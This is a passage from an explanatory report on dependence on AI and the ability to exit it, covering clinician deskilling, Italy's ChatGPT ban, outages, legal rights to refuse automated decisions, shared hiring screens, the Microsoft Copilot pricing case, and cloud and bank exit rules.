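Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less focused and less motivated when it is off.

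Comparing the days with and without AI after its introduction is fair, because they were chosen by chance. The comparison with the earlier period is much weaker. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies included in the study almost doubled. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

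Busier doctors may also have worked faster. The study had no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises this and other published objections, including that the drop in adenomas per colonoscopy was not statistically significant. That objection is not very strong, since the number fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same, which is more telling.

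The table contains another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it, even though a pooled analysis of 20 trials found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. This difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in their comparison groups were deskilled.

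In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that performance fell but interpret the drop as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots adenomas, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on other parts of the examination. This shift becomes dangerous if the tool fails and nobody has kept up the older skill. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating. It makes deskilling a serious possibility but does not establish it.

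### Learning with AI

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. The Polish doctors had been practising for nearly 28 years on average, so their results are weak evidence about trainees.

*Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice software engineers by Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. Those with access to AI were not significantly faster, understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites an experiment in which unrestricted AI access helped high-school students during practice but lowered their exam scores once they lost access.

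How people use AI seems to matter more than how often. In an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked an AI for help did worse after the researchers took it away. But *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later performance depended more closely on how much independent reasoning people had kept doing than on how many requests they had made. These experiments were short and used narrow tasks. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that data on AI use show what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it, so nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

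People can also learn from using AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it was down. Support agents see similar questions repeatedly and can remember good answers, so their work is probably easier to learn this way than debugging is.

Lost skill might also return with practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that deskilling is in principle the easiest kind of AI-related skill problem to fix, because the person once had the skill and only needs to practise again. This argument is plausible, but it isn't an empirical result. It also doesn't apply to people who never learned the skill.

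### Four days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which heavy users of language models in South Korea were asked to stop using them for four working days and keep a diary. Ten people completed the study, including six students, a junior software developer and an English teacher.

All ten got through the four days, but they did not work as they had before. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again. Others accepted lower quality; one graduate student, for example, stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several had forgotten how long tasks take without AI, and one rearranged her schedule or worked overtime to compensate. Searching the web felt laborious, and asking a colleague felt like an imposition, although two people found colleagues more helpful than the chatbot.

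The participants also saw benefits in working without AI. They understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt that the results were their own. But all of them said that using AI had held back their skills. The developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and one student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment.

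Her remark points to a limit of the study. Participants volunteered knowing when the study would end, so they could avoid the tasks they were least able to do alone. An organisation that loses AI without warning can't choose a quiet week or postpone its work for months. The study is useful for showing how people cope, but a sample of ten heavy users can't show how common these problems are.

### Why studies of Italy's ban disagree

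Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked from March 31 to April 28, 2023, which let researchers study work without it on a much larger scale. Two teams compared Italian programmers on GitHub with programmers in other European countries and reached opposite conclusions about the effect on beginners.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that less experienced users became more productive when ChatGPT was banned, perhaps because they no longer wasted time on its mistakes. But *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that beginners produced less and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

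| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time studied during the ban | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Measure of output | Whether a user did anything productive that day | Number of contributions that week |
| Beginners | About 10% more likely to be active in the first two days | 15.2% less output |
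| Experienced users | No overall change, slightly less routine work | No significant change |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the short period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, which was four working days. That can't be the whole explanation, because those days fall within the first week of the ban, and Bonabi and colleagues found that output across all Italian users fell 7.9% in that week.

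How the two teams measured output probably matters more. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether someone was active on a given day, so one contribution counted the same as ten. Beginners could have worked on more days and still produced less. The teams also chose different comparison countries.

The two studies also disagree about what Italians could use instead of ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give release dates showing that neither had officially launched in the EU by the time of the ban. Their evidence is more convincing. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working and that people could get around the ban with a virtual private network. If many people did so, the studies understate the effect of losing ChatGPT entirely.

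Such results can change substantially between drafts. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early draft, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The large fall does not appear in their 2024 paper, which replaced that draft.

The study by Bonabi and colleagues is the better guide to what happens when people go back to working without AI, because it measures how much they produced and follows them for longer. Output fell by a modest 6.4% overall, with the loss concentrated among beginners. Italian programmers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, which is weak evidence that ChatGPT had been helping them learn.

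Financial analysts may have been more dependent. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that during the ban analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. Their earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% over the same period. If the 9% refers to share prices, it reflects investors' fears as well as any work the firms failed to do.

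ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it. Few organisations had cut staff or redesigned jobs around it, so going back to working without it was probably far easier than it would be now.

### When the AI goes down

Outages test people's ability to work without AI more often than bans do. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes a count of days when user complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. Four major apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. User growth could explain part of the rise.

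Wu matched a registry of 5,868 AI outages with records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, where every new trading program and every trade is public. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer accounts released a new program. The number was low again two days later and rebounded on the third day. Existing programs continued two of the three main trading strategies as usual. Trades using the third strategy, which depends on sudden price changes, were less common during outages, and Wu could not establish why.

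The rebound suggests that many developers waited for the AI to come back instead of writing the code by hand. How soon an outage disrupts work also depends on what the AI is used for. A company that uses AI to build software still has the software when the AI fails and loses only the ability to change it quickly, but a hospital that needs its AI scribe for every new note is affected at once.

Researchers at Singapore Management University found that trading in US shares fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages. They studied only eight outages in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average, according to SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Investors can often wait two hours, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would trade during a month without AI.

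### The competitive trap

An organisation may be able to revert and still not dare to. Suppose two accounting firms compete for the same clients. If both use AI, competition forces them to pass the savings on, and they gradually lose the skills they would need without it. Their annual profits might look like this:

| | Rival uses AI | Rival works without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI | $9 million | $13 million |
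| Firm works without AI | $5 million | $10 million |

Each firm would earn $10 million if neither used AI, compared with $9 million when both do. But a firm that stops alone earns only $5 million. Each firm is better off using AI whatever its rival does, so both continue. Even if both stopped, each would have a reason to go back to AI, unlike the users of a messaging service, who would happily move once enough others had.

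The clients may welcome this because they pay less. An agreement between the firms to stop could therefore hurt the public, and competition law might forbid it. The case for a common rule is stronger when others are harmed, for instance if neither firm could do its clients' accounts during a long outage.

Individuals feel the same pressure. One of the Korean students used to think using language models was cheating, but told Oh and colleagues, "now I think you're the only one losing out if you don't."

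The trap is much weaker for an organisation that only wants to keep its staff in practice. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review field experiments in which AI raised productivity by 15–30%. If the gain is 25%, giving up AI completely cuts output by 20%, but working without it one day in ten cuts output by only 2%. *Managing the Human Fallback* analyses this choice and also finds that keeping people involved lowers output now but preserves skill for later. A firm may still invest too little in this practice, because workers can take their skills to another employer.

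### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues take the argument much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by observing that institutions serve people partly because the institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, quit or refuse to cooperate, so those in charge have a reason to listen even when the law does not force them to.

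If AI could do all this work more cheaply, that reason would weaken. Each company or government would replace people for ordinary reasons, and those that held back would fall behind. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. The effects could reinforce one another. For example, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need to please its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to influence its laws. In Hirschman's terms, people would lose the threat of exit that makes others take their complaints seriously.

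One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people have power as voters and owners as well as workers. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic. These examples don't necessarily refute their argument, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. But the examples show that an institution can keep serving people whose labour it does not need.

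Another reply is that AI could strengthen ordinary people by helping them understand policies, organise and bargain, though this depends on who controls the AI. A third reply is that people may remain necessary for longer than the argument assumes, because AI does some work badly or because customers want a person to do it. AI's small effects on employment in Denmark so far fit this view, but they come from an early stage.

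The mechanism is believable, but there is no example yet of an institution going through the whole process. The argument also gives a reason to care about reversion beyond outages, because workers have more bargaining power if their employer could still need them.

### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", in which doctors regularly work or train with the tool disabled, and separate checks of how well they perform with and without it. They did not test either measure. The Polish study was not designed to test AI-off practice, but the AI was off for 47% of the colonoscopies after its introduction. If the doctors did lose skill, having many AI-free days was not enough on its own to prevent it. Practice may need feedback on what the doctor missed, which ordinary AI-free days do not provide.

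Researchers have tested changes to the AI itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking over to an assistant when feedback made them think about how they were using it. Earlier studies found that assistants that ask guiding questions or hold back answers can prevent the loss in later performance, but did not show that people learn more than without AI. These methods suit students better than busy staff, who may switch to an assistant that just gives the answer.

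Reserve staff and drills for AI failures appear to be untested. An organisation could run a cheap first trial by switching the AI off for a day without warning and recording how much work people finish, what they postpone and how many mistakes they make. To study skill loss, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with AI in one period and without it in another. Such trials could also vary how often the doctors practise unaided, to measure how much practice they need to keep their skills.

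## Can people refuse an AI system that someone else chose?

People can rarely refuse an AI system that an employer, lender or government agency has chosen to use on them. European and California law give them some right to a decision without AI, with wide exceptions, while Colorado's new law mainly offers a human review afterwards. These people are usually not customers, so the organisation loses little when they refuse. An employer with 200 applicants for one job still has 190 if ten refuse its AI screen.

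### What the law lets people refuse

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

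The word "solely" leaves a large gap. If a recruiter looks at an AI ranking and then rejects an applicant, Article 22 may not apply, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

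California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. But according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, which protects employees and job applicants as well as customers. A business must describe the technology before using it for a significant decision and let people opt out. It has 15 business days to act on an opt-out request, according to Clearwater's *CCPA's New Era*.

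A business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Clearwater lists another exception for hiring and work-allocation tools that do not discriminate, and the National Law Review lists one for tools used only for security, fraud prevention or physical safety. A job applicant may therefore have no right to refuse. The underlying privacy law covers only for-profit businesses, so it gives benefit claimants no rights against a state agency.

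Colorado's governor signed the state's current law on automated decisions on May 14, 2026. It replaces a 2024 act that, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), included opt-out requirements. From January 1, 2027, organisations must tell people when AI materially influences a decision about them in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the AI's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but by then a flat they were refused may have been let to someone else.

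The organisation must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", as the law firm Lathrop GPM points out. People cannot sue under the new law itself. The state attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. In August 2026 the attorney general's office proposed detailed standards for human review, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law.

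| | Before the decision | After the decision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Right not to face a fully automated decision, with three exceptions | Human intervention and a chance to contest, in contract and consent cases | May 2018 |
| California | Notice and opt-out, with exceptions | Human appeal, if the business offers it instead of an opt-out | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice | Explanation, correction of data and human review if commercially reasonable | January 1, 2027 |

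None of these rights would help much with an AI scribe. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as amended by the Senate on May 6, excluded certain tools that only summarise or draft text for human review. It also exempted most health-care providers in the state, except in their employment decisions. Patients in Alberta can refuse the scribe because the health service asks for their consent.

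### How many people ask for a human?

It is too early to know how many people will use the California and Colorado rights. Article 22 is much older, but organisations rarely publish how often people invoke it.

Many people may not know there is an AI system to refuse. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants about certain automated hiring tools and how to request an alternative, although employers don't have to grant the request. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found such a notice at only 13. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so some of the others may have had nothing to disclose.

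The closest large-scale evidence on appeals comes from US health insurance. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment under Medicare Advantage, a group of private plans mostly for older Americans. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI played a part. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, but some who don't appeal probably have one too. If wrongly refused people appealed and won at these rates, about 96 in every 1,000 would get the decision changed.

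People who ask for a human instead of an AI system can end up worse off. A patient may have to collect records and wait longer for treatment. A job applicant may worry that the employer will think they have something to hide, or will fill the job before anyone reads their application. An employer that relies on AI to sort thousands of applications may have too few recruiters to offer a serious alternative.

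A human reviewer may just confirm the computer's decision. Polish job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Staff gave lack of time and fear of their supervisors among their reasons for leaving the software's decisions alone, though it might also have been right nearly every time.

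Colorado tries to prevent this by requiring a trained reviewer who looks at the main evidence, has the power to override the decision and "does not default to the system output". Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether reviewers meet that standard unless organisations publish how often their reviewers change a decision.

### When every employer uses the same screen

Someone rejected by one employer can normally try another. This works as a form of exit only if the next employer makes different mistakes.

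Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their screens are independent, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same screen and it judges each person the same way every time, the chance is 20%. For 1,000 good applicants who apply to all three:

| Number of wrong rejections | Applicants, with independent screens | Applicants, with one shared screen |
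|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |

The employers make 600 wrong rejections in total whether or not they share a screen, so an audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in both cases. With a shared screen, fewer applicants are wrongly rejected by at least one employer, but 200 good applicants get no job offer, instead of eight.

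More employers would not help these 200 people if the new employers bought the same product. With ten independent screens, only about one good applicant in ten million would fail all ten, but a shared screen would still reject one in five. The shared screen would have to cut its error rate from 20% to 0.8% to exclude as few people as the three independent screens. Borrowers and tenants face the same problem when lenders or landlords rely on the same score.

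Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues call this pattern outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, that is 20% divided by 0.8%, or 25.

In experiments on standard datasets, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt for particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers adapted it. Two employers that build their screening tools on the same language model therefore won't necessarily reject the same applicants. The risk of being rejected by both is greater if they buy the same finished product.

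Employers may adopt the same screening method even when they would all do better with different ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model in which two firms hire from the same group of candidates, and each can use either its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, they hire worse candidates on average than if both had used their own recruiters.

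This happens because the firm that chooses second learns nothing new from the shared ranking. A separate recruiter might spot a good candidate whom the first firm had overlooked. The problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, so the concern is with shared systems that are only slightly better than people.

The 0.8% figure probably makes the world without AI look fairer than it is. Human recruiters often share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent either. A shared screening system also has an advantage, because its supplier can correct a fault for every employer at once if someone finds it.

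Derek Mobley's lawsuit may be a real example. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used hiring software from the company Workday, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the claims. If he is right, applying to the next employer would not have helped him, but because the employers shared a supplier, everyone affected has a single company to sue.

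### Paying for AI to keep the rest

Customers can also end up with AI they did not choose when a supplier adds it to a product they already use. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Australian home plans of Microsoft 365, which include Word, Excel and Outlook. The yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

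Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them to accept Copilot and a higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot, but subscribers could find it only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

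Subscribers therefore had to start cancelling their access to Word and their other programs to learn that they could refuse the AI. The ACCC argues that few people would do this lightly, because the whole package has few substitutes. If all 2.7 million subscribers had stayed and paid the increase, Microsoft would have received an extra A$108 million to A$135 million a year.

Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and told subscribers about the Classic plans. It offered to refund the price difference to those who switched by the end of the year, according to InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025). But it is fighting the case. As of July 20, 2026, it had filed its defence and the court had not ruled, according to the law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026).

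In its defence, Microsoft accepts that its two emails and its October 2024 blog post did not mention the Classic plan. It describes the plan as a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. It also argues that people who subscribe to software expect new features, and that a January 2025 blog post did mention the plan. Maddocks doubts that these arguments will succeed, because a message that lists customers' options can mislead them by omitting a cheaper one.

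Even if Microsoft loses, Australians may not get a lasting right to the product without AI. The case is about what Microsoft told its customers, and the ACCC acknowledges that Microsoft decides which plans to offer. Customers elsewhere depend on their own regulators. Britain opened an investigation on July 27, 2026 and expects to give an update by the end of the year, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint about the same practice from the advocacy group Consumer NZ.

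### How 61 public systems came to an end

People cannot switch to another provider when a government agency uses an automated system to investigate them or decide on their benefits. Governments have still withdrawn some of these systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 that had been paused, cancelled or banned by governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 32 were in policing and law, and 12 were for welfare administration, mostly to detect fraud.

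The researchers, mainly from the Data Justice Lab, recorded every factor that contributed to each decision, so one system can appear in several rows:

| Factor | Number of systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
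| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |

Agencies usually made the final decision to cancel a system, often because it did not work as intended, but outside pressure helped force many of the cancellations. This pressure mattered most once a system was running. Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and critical media coverage played a part in 17. Individual opt-outs do not appear among the factors behind the cancellations.

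The sample probably overstates the influence of protest and the press. Redden and colleagues found the systems by asking experts and searching public sources, so they would have missed any that an agency dropped quietly. They also could not say what share of all public systems are cancelled, because governments kept no full register. Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed before use, many of them on facial recognition, though police in some of those places may already have tried it.

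### Opting out or ending the system

A successful opt-out can protect one person within weeks, while a court case or public campaign may take years. The Netherlands used SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, from 2014 to 2020, when a court ruled that the law behind it violated human rights. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme ran from 2016 to 2019 and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. Stopping a system does not automatically repay the people it has already harmed.

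But an opt-out leaves the system in place for everyone else. Suppose an agency's AI wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, and they appeal and win as often as the Medicare Advantage patients did. About 904 refusals a year would go uncorrected. That would be about 9,000 over ten years, or about 2,700 if a court stopped the system after three. Even litigation that takes three years would protect far more people than appeals alone.

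Individual objections can even hide a fault. If the people most likely to complain opt out, like the shippers who abandoned the Nigerian railway Hirschman described, the agency may see fewer complaints and conclude that the system has improved.

An individual complaint has much more effect when a court, regulator or journalist can use it to expose a wider problem. The SCHUFA ruling came from one person's dispute over a refused loan. The ACCC learned of the hidden Classic plan through reports from subscribers, some of whom had found it while trying to cancel. An explanation of what the AI did may be more useful for exposing such problems than a right to avoid the AI. Colorado will require organisations to provide such explanations and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Although people can't sue under the new law, the explanations could help them bring discrimination cases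 under older ones.

Audits can find faults that no single applicant could notice, but they need to cover more than one organisation. In the example of the three employers, separate audits would each find a 20% error rate but miss that the same 200 people had failed at all three. To find those people, an auditor would have to compare results for the same applicants across the employers or test the shared product directly.

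## Do laws and contracts make exit possible in practice?

Unlike a rejected job applicant, an organisation that buys an AI system has a contract with the supplier. Laws and contracts can limit what the supplier charges for leaving, require it to return data, and oblige a bank to plan ahead. They have done less to ensure that a usable replacement is ready. Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers change provider in a year, and the euro area's largest banks report that they could not easily move most of the critical work they outsource.

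### The right to switch cloud provider

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025. They can switch in the middle of a contract and don't have to give more than two months' notice. The old provider must then support the move for 30 days, or for up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible, as Mishcon de Reya's *EU Data Act* explains. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to collect its data, under the clauses that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. A switch can therefore take four months from notice to the end of data collection, or ten months if the provider needs the longer support period.

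The old provider must supply information, documents, technical support and sometimes tools, but it does not have to rebuild the service at the new provider, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The duty to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" applies only to raw computing infrastructure. For software, the provider must instead offer open interfaces and export the data in a common format.

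Under the EU Data Act, providers may charge no more than the direct cost of a switch until January 12, 2027, and nothing after that date (Loyens & Loeff). The ban covers egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out, but not penalties for ending a contract early. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act does not clearly define which penalties are acceptable. Suppose a company signs a three-year AI contract at $50,000 a month and leaves after one year, with $1.2 million still to pay. If the contract sets the penalty at half of that, leaving costs $600,000 before any technical work begins. A penalty this large might be struck down, but only if the customer brought a legal challenge.

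The ban on switching charges will probably help AI customers less than companies with huge archives, because prompts and templates are small text files that cost almost nothing to move. Most of the $300,000 that the company in the earlier example would spend on replacing its model would go to its own staff time and testing, which the ban does not cover.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers AI. It applies to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. Lawyers count ordinary online software as such a service, so models accessed through an API and AI scribes sold by subscription probably qualify too. But a customer that fine-tuned a closed model would probably get back only its own examples, prompts and outputs, because the Act lets the provider keep its trade secrets.

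The original Act made no exception for small cloud providers, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The proposal would keep the ban on switching charges but exempt most custom-made services from many of the other switching rules if the contract dated from September 12, 2025 or earlier. Small and mid-sized providers would get similar relief for their older contracts. The exemption for custom-made services matters for AI because a system adapted to one hospital or bank is usually the hardest to leave.

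### Why so few British customers move

The Competition and Markets Authority spent almost two years investigating the UK cloud services market, where customers paid £10.5 billion in 2024. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the market for raw computing, while Google, in third place, had 5–10%. Less than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Large customers often used several clouds but still spent most of their money with one.

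Egress fees, which cloud providers charge for moving data out, discouraged customers from switching, especially small customers and those that stored a lot of data relative to their total spending. Technical differences also discouraged switching. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so customers struggle to compare services or combine them, and their staff may know only one cloud. Many customers thought the cost of moving would outweigh the benefits.

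A low switching rate alone doesn't prove that customers are trapped. The CMA's case is stronger because Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which competition should normally have eliminated. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

The CMA's inquiry cleared the discounts that customers get for promising to spend a minimum amount, finding that rivals could profitably compete against them. Ofcom, the communications regulator that first examined the market, had worried in its *Cloud services market study final report* that these discounts encourage customers to use a single cloud. The CMA also concluded that AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much, though it expected AI to influence more customers' choices later.

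The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let the CMA impose binding rules on them. On March 31, 2026, the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to lower egress fees and make their clouds work better with other providers' clouds, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* reports that the changes include extending the Data Act's standards to Britain.

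Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called this "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, objected that voluntary commitments from technology giants are difficult to enforce. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* quotes both.

Six months later, the CMA thought the companies could do more. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that on October 16 it also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in business software. In November it asked for evidence about how developers use login systems and Kubernetes, a tool for running software across many machines. These questions concern the technical barriers, which cheaper data transfers don't remove.

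### Banks that must plan to leave

Financial regulators make the customer responsible for planning its exit. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support critical work. Each strategy must include a transition period for moving to a new supplier or taking the work in-house, according to A-Team Insight. Under EU rules, firms are also expected to review and test these plans, as RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* explains.

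Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, asks them to plan separately for a "stressed exit", in which the supplier fails or becomes insolvent. A bank that leaves for a better price can expect some help from its old supplier, but a bankrupt supplier may have no staff left to help. The regulator treats a stressed exit as a last resort for managing disruption. It lets the bank choose who takes over the work, including the bank's own staff.

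The best figures on whether banks can leave their suppliers come from the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. About 78% of outsourced critical functions therefore had no easy exit in either direction.

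Banks reported these figures themselves, and "difficult" could mean anything from a year of tedious work to nearly impossible. The data come from the end of 2023, before DORA applied, so they describe the problem the law was meant to solve. They also cover payment and cash services as well as IT.

Little evidence yet shows how well DORA has solved this problem. Walker reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (November 2026) that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. But these figures cover cyber and IT risk in general. To judge the exit rules, outsiders would need to know how many banks have tested an exit plan and how many have named an alternative that works.

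AI adds to the problem, because more than 85% of the banks the ECB supervises now use it, according to *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026). Many banks may not be ready even to turn a system off, which is the first step in leaving it. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so benefits if they feel unprepared.

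European regulators are still extending the rules. In October 2026 the EU's banking regulator issued guidelines for when a supplier cannot continue a critical service (Hodge, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*, 2026). In December, officials expected specialist AI developers to come under direct supervision too (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

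### A written plan and a rehearsed one

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to sort 2,000 fraud alerts a day. Its exit plan says that staff will check the alerts by hand for one day, until a backup model takes over. One Tuesday the bank switches the model off to see what happens:

| The written plan | What the rehearsal finds |
|---|---|
| Ten trained staff will check the alerts | Each can check 80 a day, so 1,200 of the 2,000 are left over |
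| The backup model will start the next day | Its security approval has lapsed and takes three days to renew |
| The existing prompts will work | The backup flags too many harmless payments until someone rewrites them |

After three days, 3,600 alerts are waiting. If the backup can handle 2,500 a day, it can keep up with new alerts and clear 500 a day from the backlog, which takes another week. The bank is back to normal after about ten days instead of one. Keeping the approval up to date would cut the backlog to 1,200 alerts and the recovery to between three and four days, but nobody reading the plan would have known to do this.

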